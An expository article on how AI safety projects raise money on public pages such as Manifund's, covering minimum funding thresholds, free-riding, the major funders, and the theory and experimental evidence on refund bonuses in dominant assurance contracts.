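# Minimum funding thresholds, early pledges and the selection of AI safety projects

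## How AI safety projects raise money in public

A minimum funding threshold is the sum a project must raise before it can collect any of its donors' pledges. AI safety projects do research, policy and training work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some ask for money on public web pages that show this minimum, the total raised so far and who has contributed. Manifund, a US charity that started in 2023, hosts many of these pages. It calls its open fundraising "a Kickstarter for nonprofits", after the website where people fund games, films and gadgets in advance.

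In early February 2026, one of the pages was for a proposal by Matthew Farr, a researcher who had spent about a year working part-time, at his own expense, on hidden assumptions in the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *[Retroactive] Funding for developing new "substrate-flexible risk" threat model* had a minimum of $10,920 and a goal of $21,840. It had raised $0, with 42 days left before it closed on March 17.

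The $10,920 minimum matters most because Farr gets nothing if pledges fall short of it. Manifund told visitors that they were "pledging to donate if the project hits its minimum goal and gets approved", and that it would otherwise return their funds. The $21,840 maximum is the larger sum he could use. It is also a limit on donations, because the site doesn't let donors exceed a project's maximum, as Jordan noted in a forum comment about a related Manifund scheme. Before the money could be released, Farr also had to sign a grant agreement and Manifund had to approve the project.

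Founders pick the minimum themselves, at least under the version of the rule in Manifund's *Impact certificates*, where investors bid for shares in a charitable project. Farr set his at exactly half of his goal. Ellen, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, asked for at least $20,000 towards a goal of $90,000, or 22%, and also had $0 with 41 days left. Farr's minimum is slightly odd because a minimum usually marks the least money a project needs to go ahead, and he had already done the work.

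Visitors can see a lot about earlier contributions. Farr's page had a tab for offers, which was empty at the time. Manifund's *Global catastrophic risks* listing page showed, without a visitor having to open each project, that a group called Safe AI Germany stood at $560 of $156,000 and that the organisers of a meeting on AI crises in India had raised $100,000. Some of the money comes from regrantors, who receive a budget from other donors and grant it at their own discretion. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the amount and the written reasons for these grants.

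### All-or-nothing and keep-it-all

Manifund uses an all-or-nothing rule, under which every donor gets their money back if pledges fall short of the minimum. Under the alternative, keep-it-all, the project keeps whatever it has raised. Some crowdfunding platforms offer both, including the small platform behind Hexbox's *What happens if the campaign fails to reach its goal?*, which calls keep-it-all "flexible funding".

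Suppose Farr's pledges had stopped at $6,000. Under all-or-nothing funding, he would have received nothing and his donors would have had $6,000 to spend elsewhere. Under keep-it-all funding, he would have received the $6,000, a little over half of the minimum he said he needed. Economists call an all-or-nothing pledge an assurance contract, meaning a promise that binds only if enough others join.

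Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?* gives three reasons for paying out only when a campaign reaches its goal. Creators know they have enough money to deliver, backers pay only if the campaign is viable, and a target gives early backers a reason to recruit others. How well these reasons apply to research depends on the project. A gadget maker with half the money for a factory order can't ship anything, but a researcher with half the money can often work for half the months, so an all-or-nothing rule may turn away money she could have used well. A conference is more like the gadget maker's project because it needs enough money to book a hall.

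### Why donors leave the bill to others

Safety research is what economists call a public good. One person's use of a published finding does not reduce what is left for others, and people who did not pay are hard to exclude. If research lowers the chance of a disaster, it protects people who gave nothing as much as those who gave.

That tempts donors to free-ride, meaning to enjoy the result and let others pay. Suppose ten donors each value a $10,920 piece of research at $3,000. Together they value it at $30,000, nearly three times its cost. But if they could buy it a dollar's worth at a time, each dollar would produce about $2.75 of value for the group and only 27 cents for the person who gave it. If each donor counts only her own 27 cents, nobody gives. In general, if *n* donors each value the research at *v* and it costs *C*, the group gains from paying whenever *nv* is greater than *C*,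 while a donor acting alone gains only if *v* is greater than *C*.

Many AI safety donors have already decided to give away a certain sum. They are tempted to let somebody else pay for a project so that they can give their own money to another one, rather than keep it. In its 2025 call for donations to its regrantors, Manifund said that its donors "aren't excited to funge against OpenPhil dollars". To funge, in the field's slang, is to pay for something another funder would have paid for anyway, and OpenPhil was Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety. Holding back is sensible for each donor, but if two donors each expect the other to pay, a project they both like may get nothing.

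### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, profiles thirteen of the field's funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money appears in more than one row because funders also give through each other.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What it is, and how projects reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Formerly Open Philanthropy; mostly its own research, some open calls |
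| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI; no application route for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Adviser to major donors; mostly its own research |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit; mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | Pooled European fund; no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Applications, which outside evaluators rank |
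| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | New in 2026; applications, which outside evaluators rank |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Fund for urgent gaps; no open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Science foundation; occasional calls |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11m | Training organisation; quick grants on application |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10m | Berlin fund; rolling applications |
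| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Public pages and regrantors |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund; rolling applications |

Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, accounts for more than half of the 2026 column. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

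The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more open, but it publishes results only after grants are decided. Jaan Tallinn, its founding donor, and Moskovitz both funded it in 2026. Twelve part-time evaluators made recommendations, and the fund then published the results of its main round, which included 115 grants worth $63.13 million. Applicants do not post a minimum funding goal for the public to meet.

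Small applicants had usually sought funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million from 2017 onwards. Its managers closed it in August 2026, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF*. EA Funds, which housed it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, starting with a seed grant of about $1 million. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to be below $150,000.

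The thirteen funders together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund's $8 million is 0.4% of that, down from about 1% the year before, when it gave $6 million. The share from donors who come across projects on its public pages is even smaller, because a large part of Manifund's money comes from another fund and from regrantors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.77 million of the $7.05 million that went through the site between January and the start of November 2026. Regrantors account for $5.64 million of the $18 million that Manifund has sent to projects since it began.

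Most AI safety money moves privately, with no public minimum and no running total that other donors can see. The organisers of grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects looking for money, have also said that "most AI safety funding is distributed privately by a few large funds". Manifund quoted this when it advertised their first grant round.

Public pages matter more to small projects than that share suggests. Manifund's 2026 funding averages about $42,000 per project, while the average grant was about $549,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and $3.2 million in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund. Brooks, Samworth and colleagues argue in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that grants of $5,000 to $50,000 are often too small for a large institution to evaluate at a reasonable cost, and that new donors rarely hear of such projects because word spreads through private emails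 and chat channels. When their team publicly offered $1 million, it received 581 applications, and 33 projects got funding.

The biggest unknown is the new wealth of people who work at AI laboratories. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026. About half of its staff take part in a share-donation programme, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that they have committed about $23 billion in stock, before the company's matching gifts. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The $23 billion is for every kind of charity, and nobody knows how much will reach AI safety. One percent would be $230 million, almost thirty times what Manifund expects to handle in 2026. Manifund has said that many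 of its best regrantors were laboratory employees, and it now wants such people to pay for part of their own granting budgets.

Few people decide which projects get funded, and many of them know each other. At least two of the evaluators named in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, also evaluate for Lightcone Commons. Tallinn and Moskovitz give through both. Funders this close can settle who pays by talking to each other. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first Lightcone Commons round on condition that others put in another $10 million, which in effect set a minimum for the round. When several funders in that round want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Crowdfunding experiments, by contrast, mostly study strangers who give small sums and cannot confer. Their results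 may apply best to the small projects that the large funders never discuss.

### Two questions, and what counts as a good choice

A page like Farr's raises questions about what the minimum does and how a visible early pledge affects later donors. The minimum may draw in donors who would not risk paying for half a project, or it may stop projects that could have done something useful with less. A visitor to Safe AI Germany's page could read $560 out of $156,000 as an early start, or as a sign that most people had looked and decided not to give. If a well-known researcher had pledged $50,000, the visitor might reasonably have trusted that judgement, or might have stopped forming her own. The two effects can also interact, since an early pledge brings a project closer to its minimum and so makes it more likely that the next donor's money will be used.

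To tell whether any of this leads donors to better projects, there has to be some measure of better. Merit is the good a project could be expected to do, per dollar, on the evidence available when donors fund it, counting possible harm:

merit = (expected good − expected harm) ÷ cost

A $50,000 project with a one-in-ten chance of doing $2 million worth of good has an expected good of $200,000. Dividing that by its cost gives a merit of 4. A second $50,000 project, certain to do $100,000 worth of good, has a merit of 2. The first project is the better choice even though it has a nine-in-ten chance of failing. EA Funds reasons in the same way about early-stage grants, expecting most to do little good and a few to do enough to make up for the rest. If the first project also had a one-in-twenty chance of doing $2 million worth of harm, for example by publishing a method that makes dangerous systems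 easier to build, its merit would fall to 2 and the two projects would tie. Funders worry about this kind of harm. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants because people disagreed about whether the grants would do more good than harm.

A project's merit is its expected impact, judged at the time of the funding decision. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers took a similar view when they described their duty to donors as "maximising the expected impact" of the money. How a project turned out is weaker evidence of merit because luck affects the outcome. Money raised later is weaker still, though Manifund relies on it when reviewing its early regrants. If later donors gave because earlier ones had, the amount raised is partly an effect of the first grant and cannot show that the grant was a good choice.

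A project's cost-effectiveness can also change with its budget. The first $20,000 for AI Safety Camp might do far more good per dollar than the next $70,000, or far less if $20,000 is too little to run the programme properly.

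## Refundable pledges and refund bonuses

A donor who likes a project may still hold back because she expects others to give too little and doesn't want to waste her money, or because she expects them to pay for it without her. A refund removes the fear of waste but not the wish to free-ride.

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) illustrates the difference with a town that faces a flood. Each resident decides whether to help build a six-foot dike, which will hold back the river. A lower dike would be useless. The table gives one resident's payoff under three sets of rules.

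| Rule | Her choice | Others stay home | Others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| No contract | Help | −100 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people agree | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people agree | Help | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | Stay home | 0 | 0 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | Help | 0 | 900 |

With no contract, she does better to stay home whether or not the others help. If they stay home, she loses 100 by helping to build a dike that won't hold. If they help, she gains 50 by staying home. Tabarrok points out that only the 50 comes from free-riding. When nobody else helps, she has no one to free-ride on, and even a resident who would never knowingly free-ride has no reason to work on a dike that won't hold.

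The mayor can remove the risk of losing 100 by announcing that work will start only if enough people to finish the dike come to the town hall. This is an assurance contract, and an all-or-nothing refund removes the same kind of risk for donors. But a resident who expects the others to turn up still gains 50 by staying home.

The mayor could also promise to start only if everyone agrees. That prevents free-riding, because the dike won't be built if even one person refuses. It also makes universal agreement an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by changing their choice alone. In 1989 Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed that selfish people can reach a similar equilibrium when each chooses how much to give towards a threshold and gets their money back if the total falls short.

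Nobody pledging is also an equilibrium. A resident who expects her neighbours to refuse gains nothing by agreeing, and if agreeing involves any expense or effort, even a walk to the town hall, she will refuse too. Her neighbours can reason the same way about her. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria for a town of 25 people, and the dike gets built in only one of them.

A donor who pledges $5,000 to an AI safety project with six weeks left in its campaign can't safely promise the same money to anyone else until the campaign closes. If she thinks the campaign will fail, she has a reason not to pledge, even though she would get all of her money back.

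Refunds alone may not change giving much. *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which every contribution did some good and reaching a threshold did extra good. Contributions were only weakly higher when people automatically got their money back if the threshold was missed. But almost all the groups reached the threshold, so few people could have benefited from a refund. Economists have also tested refunds on real donors, in a university campaign that mainly concerned lead gifts, the large gifts a charity announces before it asks everyone else.

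### How a bonus changes the choice

Tabarrok's remedy is to pay pledgers a bonus if the campaign fails. His contract has three terms, (F, S, K). If fewer than K donors accept, the founder pays F to each donor who accepted. If K or more accept, each of them pays S and the founder carries out the project, which is worth V to every donor, including those who refused to pay.

Suppose there are N donors, the contract requires all of them to accept (K = N), and each values the project above its price (V > S). A donor who refuses gets nothing. If she accepts, she gets V − S when all the others accept and F when at least one of them refuses. Both amounts are above zero, so accepting is better whatever the others do. Economists call such a choice dominant, and Tabarrok named the arrangement a dominant assurance contract.

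Since everyone accepts, the founder never pays the bonus, and in theory it can be tiny as long as it covers the trouble of pledging. Tabarrok compares the bonus to deposit insurance. People who know they will get their savings back have no reason to start a run on the bank, so the insurer doesn't have to pay.

Suppose ten donors each value a project at $9,000. The founder asks each for $6,000, sets the minimum at $60,000 so all ten must pledge, and offers a $500 bonus if the campaign fails. The top two rows of this table show one donor's choice. The other rows show what happens if the project needs only $48,000, so eight pledges are enough.

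| Pledges needed | Pledges from the other nine | She pledges | She refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Nine | $3,000 | $0 |
| Ten | Eight or fewer | $500 | $0 |
| Eight | Eight or nine | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Eight | Seven | $3,000 | $0 |
| Eight | Six or fewer | $500 | $0 |

When the project needs all ten pledges, pledging is the better choice in both rows. When it needs only eight, the incentive to free-ride returns, because a donor who expects eight others to pledge does better by keeping her $6,000 and still getting the full $9,000 benefit.

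Tabarrok shows that the project can still go ahead in this case, with exactly K donors paying and the rest contributing nothing. But there are 45 ways to pick eight donors out of ten, and everyone would rather be one of the two who don't pay. If they can't agree on who pays and each pledges with the same probability, that probability settles where pledging and refusing are equally attractive. In this example it is about 69%, and the project gets its eight pledges only about 35% of the time, whereas success was certain with no spare donors. Without the bonus, the donors would pledge with a probability of 63% and the project would succeed 22% of the time.

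In *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023), Yaseen Mowzer, who later built a website for these contracts, promoted them as an answer to free-riding. One reader correctly replied that they solve the coordination problem instead. The rule that everyone must pledge stops free-riding, and the bonus only removes the equilibrium in which nobody pledges.

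A public fundraising page can't have that rule, because its minimum is a sum of money that any mixture of donors can supply, and the founder doesn't know who they will be. A handful of large AI safety funders could in principle agree that each of them is necessary, but they could also coordinate by talking to each other. Jaan Tallinn's conditional offer to Lightcone Commons was an assurance contract with no bonus.

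### When the founder has to guess

The proof also assumes the founder knows that every donor values the project above S. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that people would understate how much they wanted a public good to pay less for it, so no market could find the right amount to supply. *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, a post on Tabarrok's co-written blog Marginal Revolution, presents refund bonuses as a challenge to that view. The challenge is only partial, because Tabarrok's 1998 paper concentrates on getting people to pay and leaves aside how to find out what they want.

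The paper does include a version in which only the donor knows her own value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She accepts the contract if her value is above a cut-off, which depends on the price, the bonus and the number of acceptances required. If the founder raises the price, each donor who accepts pays more, but fewer are willing to accept.

The most profitable contract sets the cut-off at about a half and requires about half of the donors to accept. Each donor has an even chance of being above the cut-off, so the project goes ahead only about half the time. Tabarrok sets the project's cost to zero in this example, so every failure means losing a project worth having.

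The terms would also alarm most founders. With many donors, the bonus has to be about as large as the pledge. With 101 donors, the founder can expect to make about 2 from a project worth about 50 to the donors in total. That leaves little to cover a real project's costs, and adding costs makes the best contract stricter and success less likely. A charity that only wants to break even could offer easier terms than a profit-seeking founder, but it would still have to guess what donors would pay.

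Success is much more likely if donors place similar values on the project. In another example, 100 donors have values that cluster closely around a half, and the best contract requires all of them to accept. Tabarrok puts its chance of success at over 99%, though his own figures imply about 90%.

AI safety donors probably don't agree that closely, since disputes over possible harm led the Survival and Flourishing Fund to seek outside opinions. When views differ that much, a founder loses most of her possible donors if she sets a high price, and needs nearly all of them to pledge if she sets a low one.

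### Experiments with students

The theory doesn't show how much a modest bonus would help people who don't work out equilibria. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested this on 280 students at Purdue University in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars (worth $6) for each of two projects. Each student's value for a project was a random number between 20 and 100 that the others couldn't see. Students could watch the pledges come in and add to their own, but they couldn't withdraw a pledge.

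The economists compared campaigns without a bonus to campaigns that paid a 20% bonus on every pledge if the campaign failed. In a third version, only pledges made in the first minute earned the bonus.

| | No bonus | 20% on any pledge | 20% on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that reached 300 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when they failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus cost per campaign | 0 | 21 | 13 |
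| Founder's average surplus if the project costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |

Both bonuses clearly raised the success rate. The difference between the two, 60.5% and 67.0%, could easily be chance, but paying only early pledgers cost about 40% less. Students tended to wait when every pledge could earn a bonus. The typical campaign then took 110 of its 120 seconds to get close enough to the target that one person would have gained by funding the rest alone. When the bonus stopped at the halfway mark, the typical campaign got that close in 58 seconds, which left far more time for someone to fund the rest.

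In failed campaigns, 22% of the students pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with about 8% with either bonus. This is some evidence that bonuses bring in people who would otherwise pledge nothing, although the economists didn't design the experiment to measure that.

The size of the bonus seemed to matter. A 10% bonus on early pledges produced a success rate of 49%, not much above the 43.5% without one. The team also tried fixed bonuses for anyone who pledged at least 30, and the success rate was 50% with a bonus of 3 and 63% with a bonus of 6.

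Cason and colleagues conclude that refund bonuses can pay for themselves, but their evidence for this is weaker. They assume that the founder sets the target about 10% above the project's cost and keeps the difference. The early bonus then left her with 16.4 per campaign instead of 15.4, a gap well within the margin of error. The bonus on any pledge left her with only 3.1. An AI safety project that set its minimum at exactly what it needed would have no surplus from successful campaigns to cover the bonuses it owed when campaigns failed.

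The same three economists have since tested bonuses on the landowner holdout problem, where a developer needs several plots and each owner hopes to be the last to sell. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), when there was a bonus, students playing the owners made 35% more sales by the second half of the sessions and reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often. Some owners could hold out without stopping the deal, so the experiment is closer to the example with two spare donors than to Tabarrok's original proof. The results suggest that a bonus can still help a lot when free-riding is possible.

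Like most crowdfunding experiments, these used participants who couldn't confer, so the results apply best to small public campaigns. The students also knew exactly what each project was worth to them, while a donor to a research project has to estimate it.

Every project in the 2021 experiment was worth funding, because the ten students' values for it always added up to at least 469, against a target of 300. A higher success rate was therefore always an improvement, and the experiment could not show whether bonuses would also lead to the funding of projects worth less than they cost.

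### Whether a bonus identifies better projects

A founder who offers a bonus is betting her own money that she will reach the minimum. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that investors can learn something about the project from this bet. In their model, the founder knows whether her project is good, and each investor has a private signal that is right with probability *a*. A bad project attracts fewer investors, so it is more likely to fail and leave its founder with bonuses to pay.

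Without bonuses, poor signals can stop investment altogether. In one example, a project needs three of ten investors. If *a* is 0.7, investing can be worthwhile for those with a good signal. If *a* is 0.6, too many bad projects reach the threshold by luck, and everyone does better keeping their money somewhere safe, even though good projects are available.

Refund bonuses can bring investors back, but they can't perfectly separate good projects from bad ones. If only good projects offered bonuses, investors would trust every bonus, so founders of bad projects would start offering them too. In the model's equilibrium, good projects always offer a bonus and bad projects sometimes do.

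To test this, the economists had 168 students take turns as founders and investors. A project went ahead only if both of its investors backed it. Each then gained $3 if the project was good and lost $1 if it was bad. An investor who stayed out was sure to gain $1.50. If a project was bad, each investor had a one-in-four chance of finding out. A founder could offer a $1 bonus to an investor who had backed the project alone. In some sessions the founders chose whether to offer the bonus, and in others a computer assigned it at random.

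Founders offered a refund bonus for 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones. About 43% of all projects were good, so about 63% of those with a bonus were good, compared with about a quarter of those without. Investors noticed this difference, and good projects got funding 45.9% of the time when founders chose whether to offer the bonus, compared with 17.5% when the computer chose. The founders' choices didn't help bad projects overall; they got funding 12.7% of the time when founders chose and 13.5% when the computer did.

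This is the best evidence that bonuses can improve the selection of projects that get funded, as well as increase their number. It may not carry over well to AI safety, because the students playing founders knew for certain whether their projects were good, while a researcher with a new idea for controlling advanced AI does not. Cason and colleagues acknowledge that a generous bonus may be a sign of overconfidence.

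A bonus shows that the founder expects to reach her minimum. In the experiment, this expectation was correlated with quality because investors had some chance of spotting a bad project. In AI safety, it may be correlated with having rich friends. A well-connected founder who has already heard privately from three donors can offer a large bonus at almost no risk, while an unknown researcher with a better project can't. The founder also owes no bonus if her project is funded and then does harm, so the bonus doesn't indicate how much harm the project might do.

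### Trials with real money

People have tried refund bonuses outside the laboratory only a few times, mostly for very small sums. In January 2023 the blogger Arjun Panickssery offered to review Steven Pinker's book *The Sense of Style* if ten people sent him $20 each by a deadline. If fewer did, he would send $25 back to each person who had paid. Nine people sent money, so he lost $45 on the bonuses.

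Most of the nine joined after Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contracts for Book Reviews and Blog Posts* (2023) mentioned the offer and encouraged readers who thought it would fail to send Panickssery money. He thought that several had joined for the novelty or the bonus. He later realised that the review didn't need this kind of contract, since he could simply have sent it to people who paid for it.

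He tried again that summer, asking for $700 to host seven weekly dinners in Berkeley. This time Panickssery promised a 25% bonus if the money fell short, which it did. Mowzer's 2023 post lists both attempts and two others. The Center for Election Science, a US charity, raised $300 from 20 people, three of whom pledged in the last half hour. An appeal to fund a dark mode for the forecasting site Manifold missed its target of 2,500 in play money.

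Mowzer then offered a contract of his own, asking for $629 to spend a month building a website where other people could use such contracts. He had planned to ask for $829 but lowered the price when a prediction market gave him poor odds. He reached the target on September 2, the day that Marginal Revolution's *Towards a Platform for Dominant Assurance Contracts* (2023) publicised his contract. He had raised $2,172.67 by the close.

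About 70% of the money was more than the contract required, so the total may overstate how well the contract worked. Once the total passed $629, further pledges could not earn a bonus and were not needed to fund the project. Tabarrok's theory predicts that nobody would give at that point. Those who did probably liked Mowzer or his idea, and they might have given to an ordinary appeal. Counting his campaign, two of the five trials met their targets. None had a comparison group without a bonus, so they can't show whether the bonus made any difference.

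Mowzer launched the website EnsureDone in November 2023 with three projects. In May 2024, Cason and colleagues thought it was too early to evaluate. Mowzer has since posted on the forum LessWrong about meetups in Cape Town but not about how the three projects did, and his profile there still names EnsureDone as his platform. He had warned that he would probably stop posting there, so his silence about the projects doesn't prove that the site failed. According to Cason and colleagues, the Honduran private city of Próspera has also used refund bonuses to pay for local public goods, but use in the field has been sporadic. Nearly three decades after Tabarrok's paper, no platform has published results from using them regularly.

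In its review of 2023, Manifund listed dominant assurance contracts among the mechanisms it might experiment with as an addition to its crowdfunding, but it seems never to have tried them. It did run a set of "assurance contract auctions", in which investors' offers went through only if together they covered a founder's minimum costs by a set date. Those auctions had no refund bonus, and neither did Matthew Farr's page. The closest thing to a trial was the dark-mode appeal by Austin Chen, who helped to set up Manifund.

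### Who pays the bonus, and who collects it

Founders of small AI safety projects are badly placed to offer bonuses. If Farr had promised 20% and his pledges had stopped just short of his $10,920 minimum, he would have owed his donors nearly $2,200. Limiting the bonus to early pledges would have reduced the amount, but he would still have had to find the money just as he learned that he had no funding. Even the students in the signalling experiment offered no bonus on 30% of their good projects, although founders of good projects earned an average of $2.39 a round when they offered one and $1.65 when they didn't.

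Someone other than the project's organizer could pay the refund bonuses. Gitcoin's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a guide from a platform that funds open-source software, suggests sponsors. Mowzer suggests advertisers, who would take a cut if the campaign succeeded. In AI safety, a large funder could pay the bonuses fairly cheaply, since it would owe them only when campaigns failed. Many donors have already decided how much to give away, so they would probably give some of the bonus money to other projects.

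But a bonus that costs the founder nothing doesn't show that she has confidence in her project. In the signalling experiment, bonuses that the computer assigned at random raised the funding rate from 6.5% to 29% for good projects and from 6% to 21% for bad ones. A sponsor who offered bonuses to every project on a site might likewise increase funding for all of them without much improving the selection. A sponsor who picked the projects carefully would avoid this, but donors would then be relying on the sponsor's judgement and might do as well to follow its ordinary grants.

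Some people may pledge only because they expect the campaign to fail. They take a real risk, because they have to pay if it succeeds. Someone who doesn't care about the project at all breaks even when the probability of failure is

S ÷ (S + F)

A speculator needs to be more than 92% sure of failure to pledge $6,000 for a $500 bonus, and more than 80% sure with Panickssery's $20 pledge and $5 bonus. Small bonuses therefore put off most speculators, and doubters who followed the advice on Tabarrok's blog to pledge risked having to pay if the project was funded.

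Mowzer welcomes speculators, arguing that when a campaign is falling behind, they will pledge to collect the bonus and so bring it closer to its target. This helps if the project deserves the money, but several speculators who each expect the others to stay away could accidentally fund a worthless or harmful project that none of them wanted. Speculators also make it harder to judge a project's quality from other people's pledges, since a $6,000 pledge might come from someone who admires the project or from someone betting that the campaign will fail.

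Few AI safety donors are likely to pledge thousands of dollars in bad faith on a page that shows their names. Many donors in the field know each other, so the damage to their reputations would outweigh a $500 bonus. A public site that offered bonuses to strangers would have less protection against bad-faith pledges.

Bonuses are also of little use if the founder would do the work anyway. A donor's pledge matters under Tabarrok's contract because the project won't happen without it. If she suspects the project will happen anyway, she can refuse to pay and still expect the benefit. Chen's appeal for Manifold's dark mode missed its target, but Manifold built the dark mode anyway. Mowzer had suggested that businesses such as Element, which gives away the code for its chat software, could use these contracts. A commenter whom Mowzer later quoted pointed out that the contracts would help only if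 Element were willing to stop developing the software when it didn't get the money.

AI safety researchers find it hard to convince donors that they will stop work if a campaign fails. Donors know that researchers often care enough about the problem to carry on unpaid for a while, and that one whose public campaign fails can apply to a private fund the next day. The organizers of a conference that needs $40,000 to book its hall can credibly threaten to cancel, as can those of a training course that has to hire teachers. Farr had done his work before he asked for any money, so a refund bonus could not have made the work depend on any donor's pledge.

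## How the minimum is set and which projects it favours

Some projects have a technical minimum, a sum below which nobody could do the work. Others have a chosen minimum, below which the founder could still do something useful but would prefer not to start. A donor can often tell which it is by asking what would happen if the project raised 10% less.

A salary rarely has a technical minimum. If a researcher asks for $60,000 to work for a year and gets $54,000, she stops about five weeks early. If she has to leave a job first, she may sensibly refuse to leave for less than six months' pay, or $30,000. But that minimum is her choice, and a colleague with savings might start with far less.

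Whether a compute run (a long calculation on rented chips) needs its full budget depends on the experiment. If a researcher needs $40,000 to train a model and runs out of money at $36,000, she has an unfinished model. She could train a smaller one instead, unless she is studying behaviour that appears only in large models. If she is testing an existing model on 1,000 problems, with 10% less money she can still test it on 900 and loses very little.

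A conference has a technical minimum, the price of the hall, but its budget above that is divisible. Once the organisers have paid for the hall, another $1,000 might buy one more speaker's flight. Even the technical minimum depends on what they would still count as holding the conference, since they could book a smaller hall or meet online.

### AI Safety Camp's budgets

A research camp is harder to classify. AI Safety Camp runs online and puts newcomers into teams that work on a research or policy project for about three months. It needs no venue, and much of the money goes to its organisers. Before its 11th edition, the camp published what it would do with four different sums. The last column divides each increase in funding by the number of extra projects it would support.

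| Raised | What it pays for | Projects | Cost per extra project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Two organisers on $18,000 each, with no full edition | 10 | $1,500 |
| $40,000 | A full edition, with two organisers on $30,500 each | 25 | $1,667 |
| $70,000 | A third organiser | 35 | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | Stipends for participants who need them | 40 | $46,000 |

The first two rows look cheap partly because the camp had about $21,000 left over from earlier editions and planned to spend it on salaries. The last row looks expensive because most of that money would support people already in the other projects. Even so, the cost per project hardly changes between $15,000 and $40,000. The organisers needed $40,000 for what they considered a full edition, but they could have run the same edition with $36,000 if each had taken $2,000 less, so their minimum depended on how little pay they would accept.

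That decision changed from year to year. For its tenth edition, AI Safety Camp set a threshold of $28,000, which it thought might fund a minimal version in which the organisers supported project leaders for the first two and a half months and the leaders then continued on their own. Five donors had offered a total of $7,000, which they would get back unless others gave another $21,000. The camp raised $65,500 on Manifund and ran 32 projects, paying stipends only to participants in low-income countries.

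For the 12th edition, Ellen set the minimum at $20,000 but put the basic costs as high as $126,000. Even if the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched every dollar, a campaign that only just reached the minimum would raise less than a third of that. He doesn't explain on his page what the camp would do with so little. Donors could be sure of a refund if pledges totalled less than $20,000, but a total just above that might not pay for a camp.

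### The founder's trade-off

A high minimum reassures donors that the work won't start short of money, but it increases the founder's risk of getting nothing. Manifund saw founders struggle with this tradeoff in the Manifold Community Fund, a small funding round for projects that would help users of the forecasting site Manifold. To keep things simple, Manifund made each project's minimum equal to its goal. This forced founders to weigh the chance of raising more against the chance of raising anything, and Manifund concluded that the change had made the process more confusing.

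Suppose AI Safety Camp has an 80% chance of raising at least $15,000 and a 30% chance of raising at least $40,000. With a minimum of $15,000, it runs 25 projects 30% of the time and ten projects 50% of the time, for an average of 12.5. With a minimum of $40,000, it runs either 25 projects or none, so it needs a 50% chance of success to match that average. In general, the higher minimum is better for the founder if

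*q* > *p* + (*r* − *p*) × (*s* ÷ *f*)

where *q* is the chance of reaching the higher sum when it is the minimum, *p* is the chance of reaching it anyway, *r* is the chance of reaching the lower sum, and *s* and *f* are the values of the small and full versions.

The camp's higher minimum therefore has to raise the chance of getting $40,000 from 30% to 50%, by winning over donors who would otherwise hold back. If donors ignore the minimum, raising it only costs the camp money. In that case, a founder should set it at the smallest sum she would still want to start with.

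Donors may want a higher minimum than the founder does. When a campaign fails, the founder loses the project, but donors get their money back and can fund something else. A donor would prefer that the small version of the camp not go ahead if it is worse than the next project on their list.

### When a minimum is hard to believe

A minimum reassures donors only if they believe the founder would turn down a smaller sum. Manifund lets founders set the minimum and the deadline. A founder who can change them later could lower the minimum or extend the deadline when a campaign falls short.

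Deadlines are sometimes extended. In March 2023, during Manifund's first funding round, Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants update* said auctions due to close on March 8 might stay open until March 12. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, was behind schedule rather than trying to rescue a failing project, but four extra days can still give such a project time to reach its minimum.

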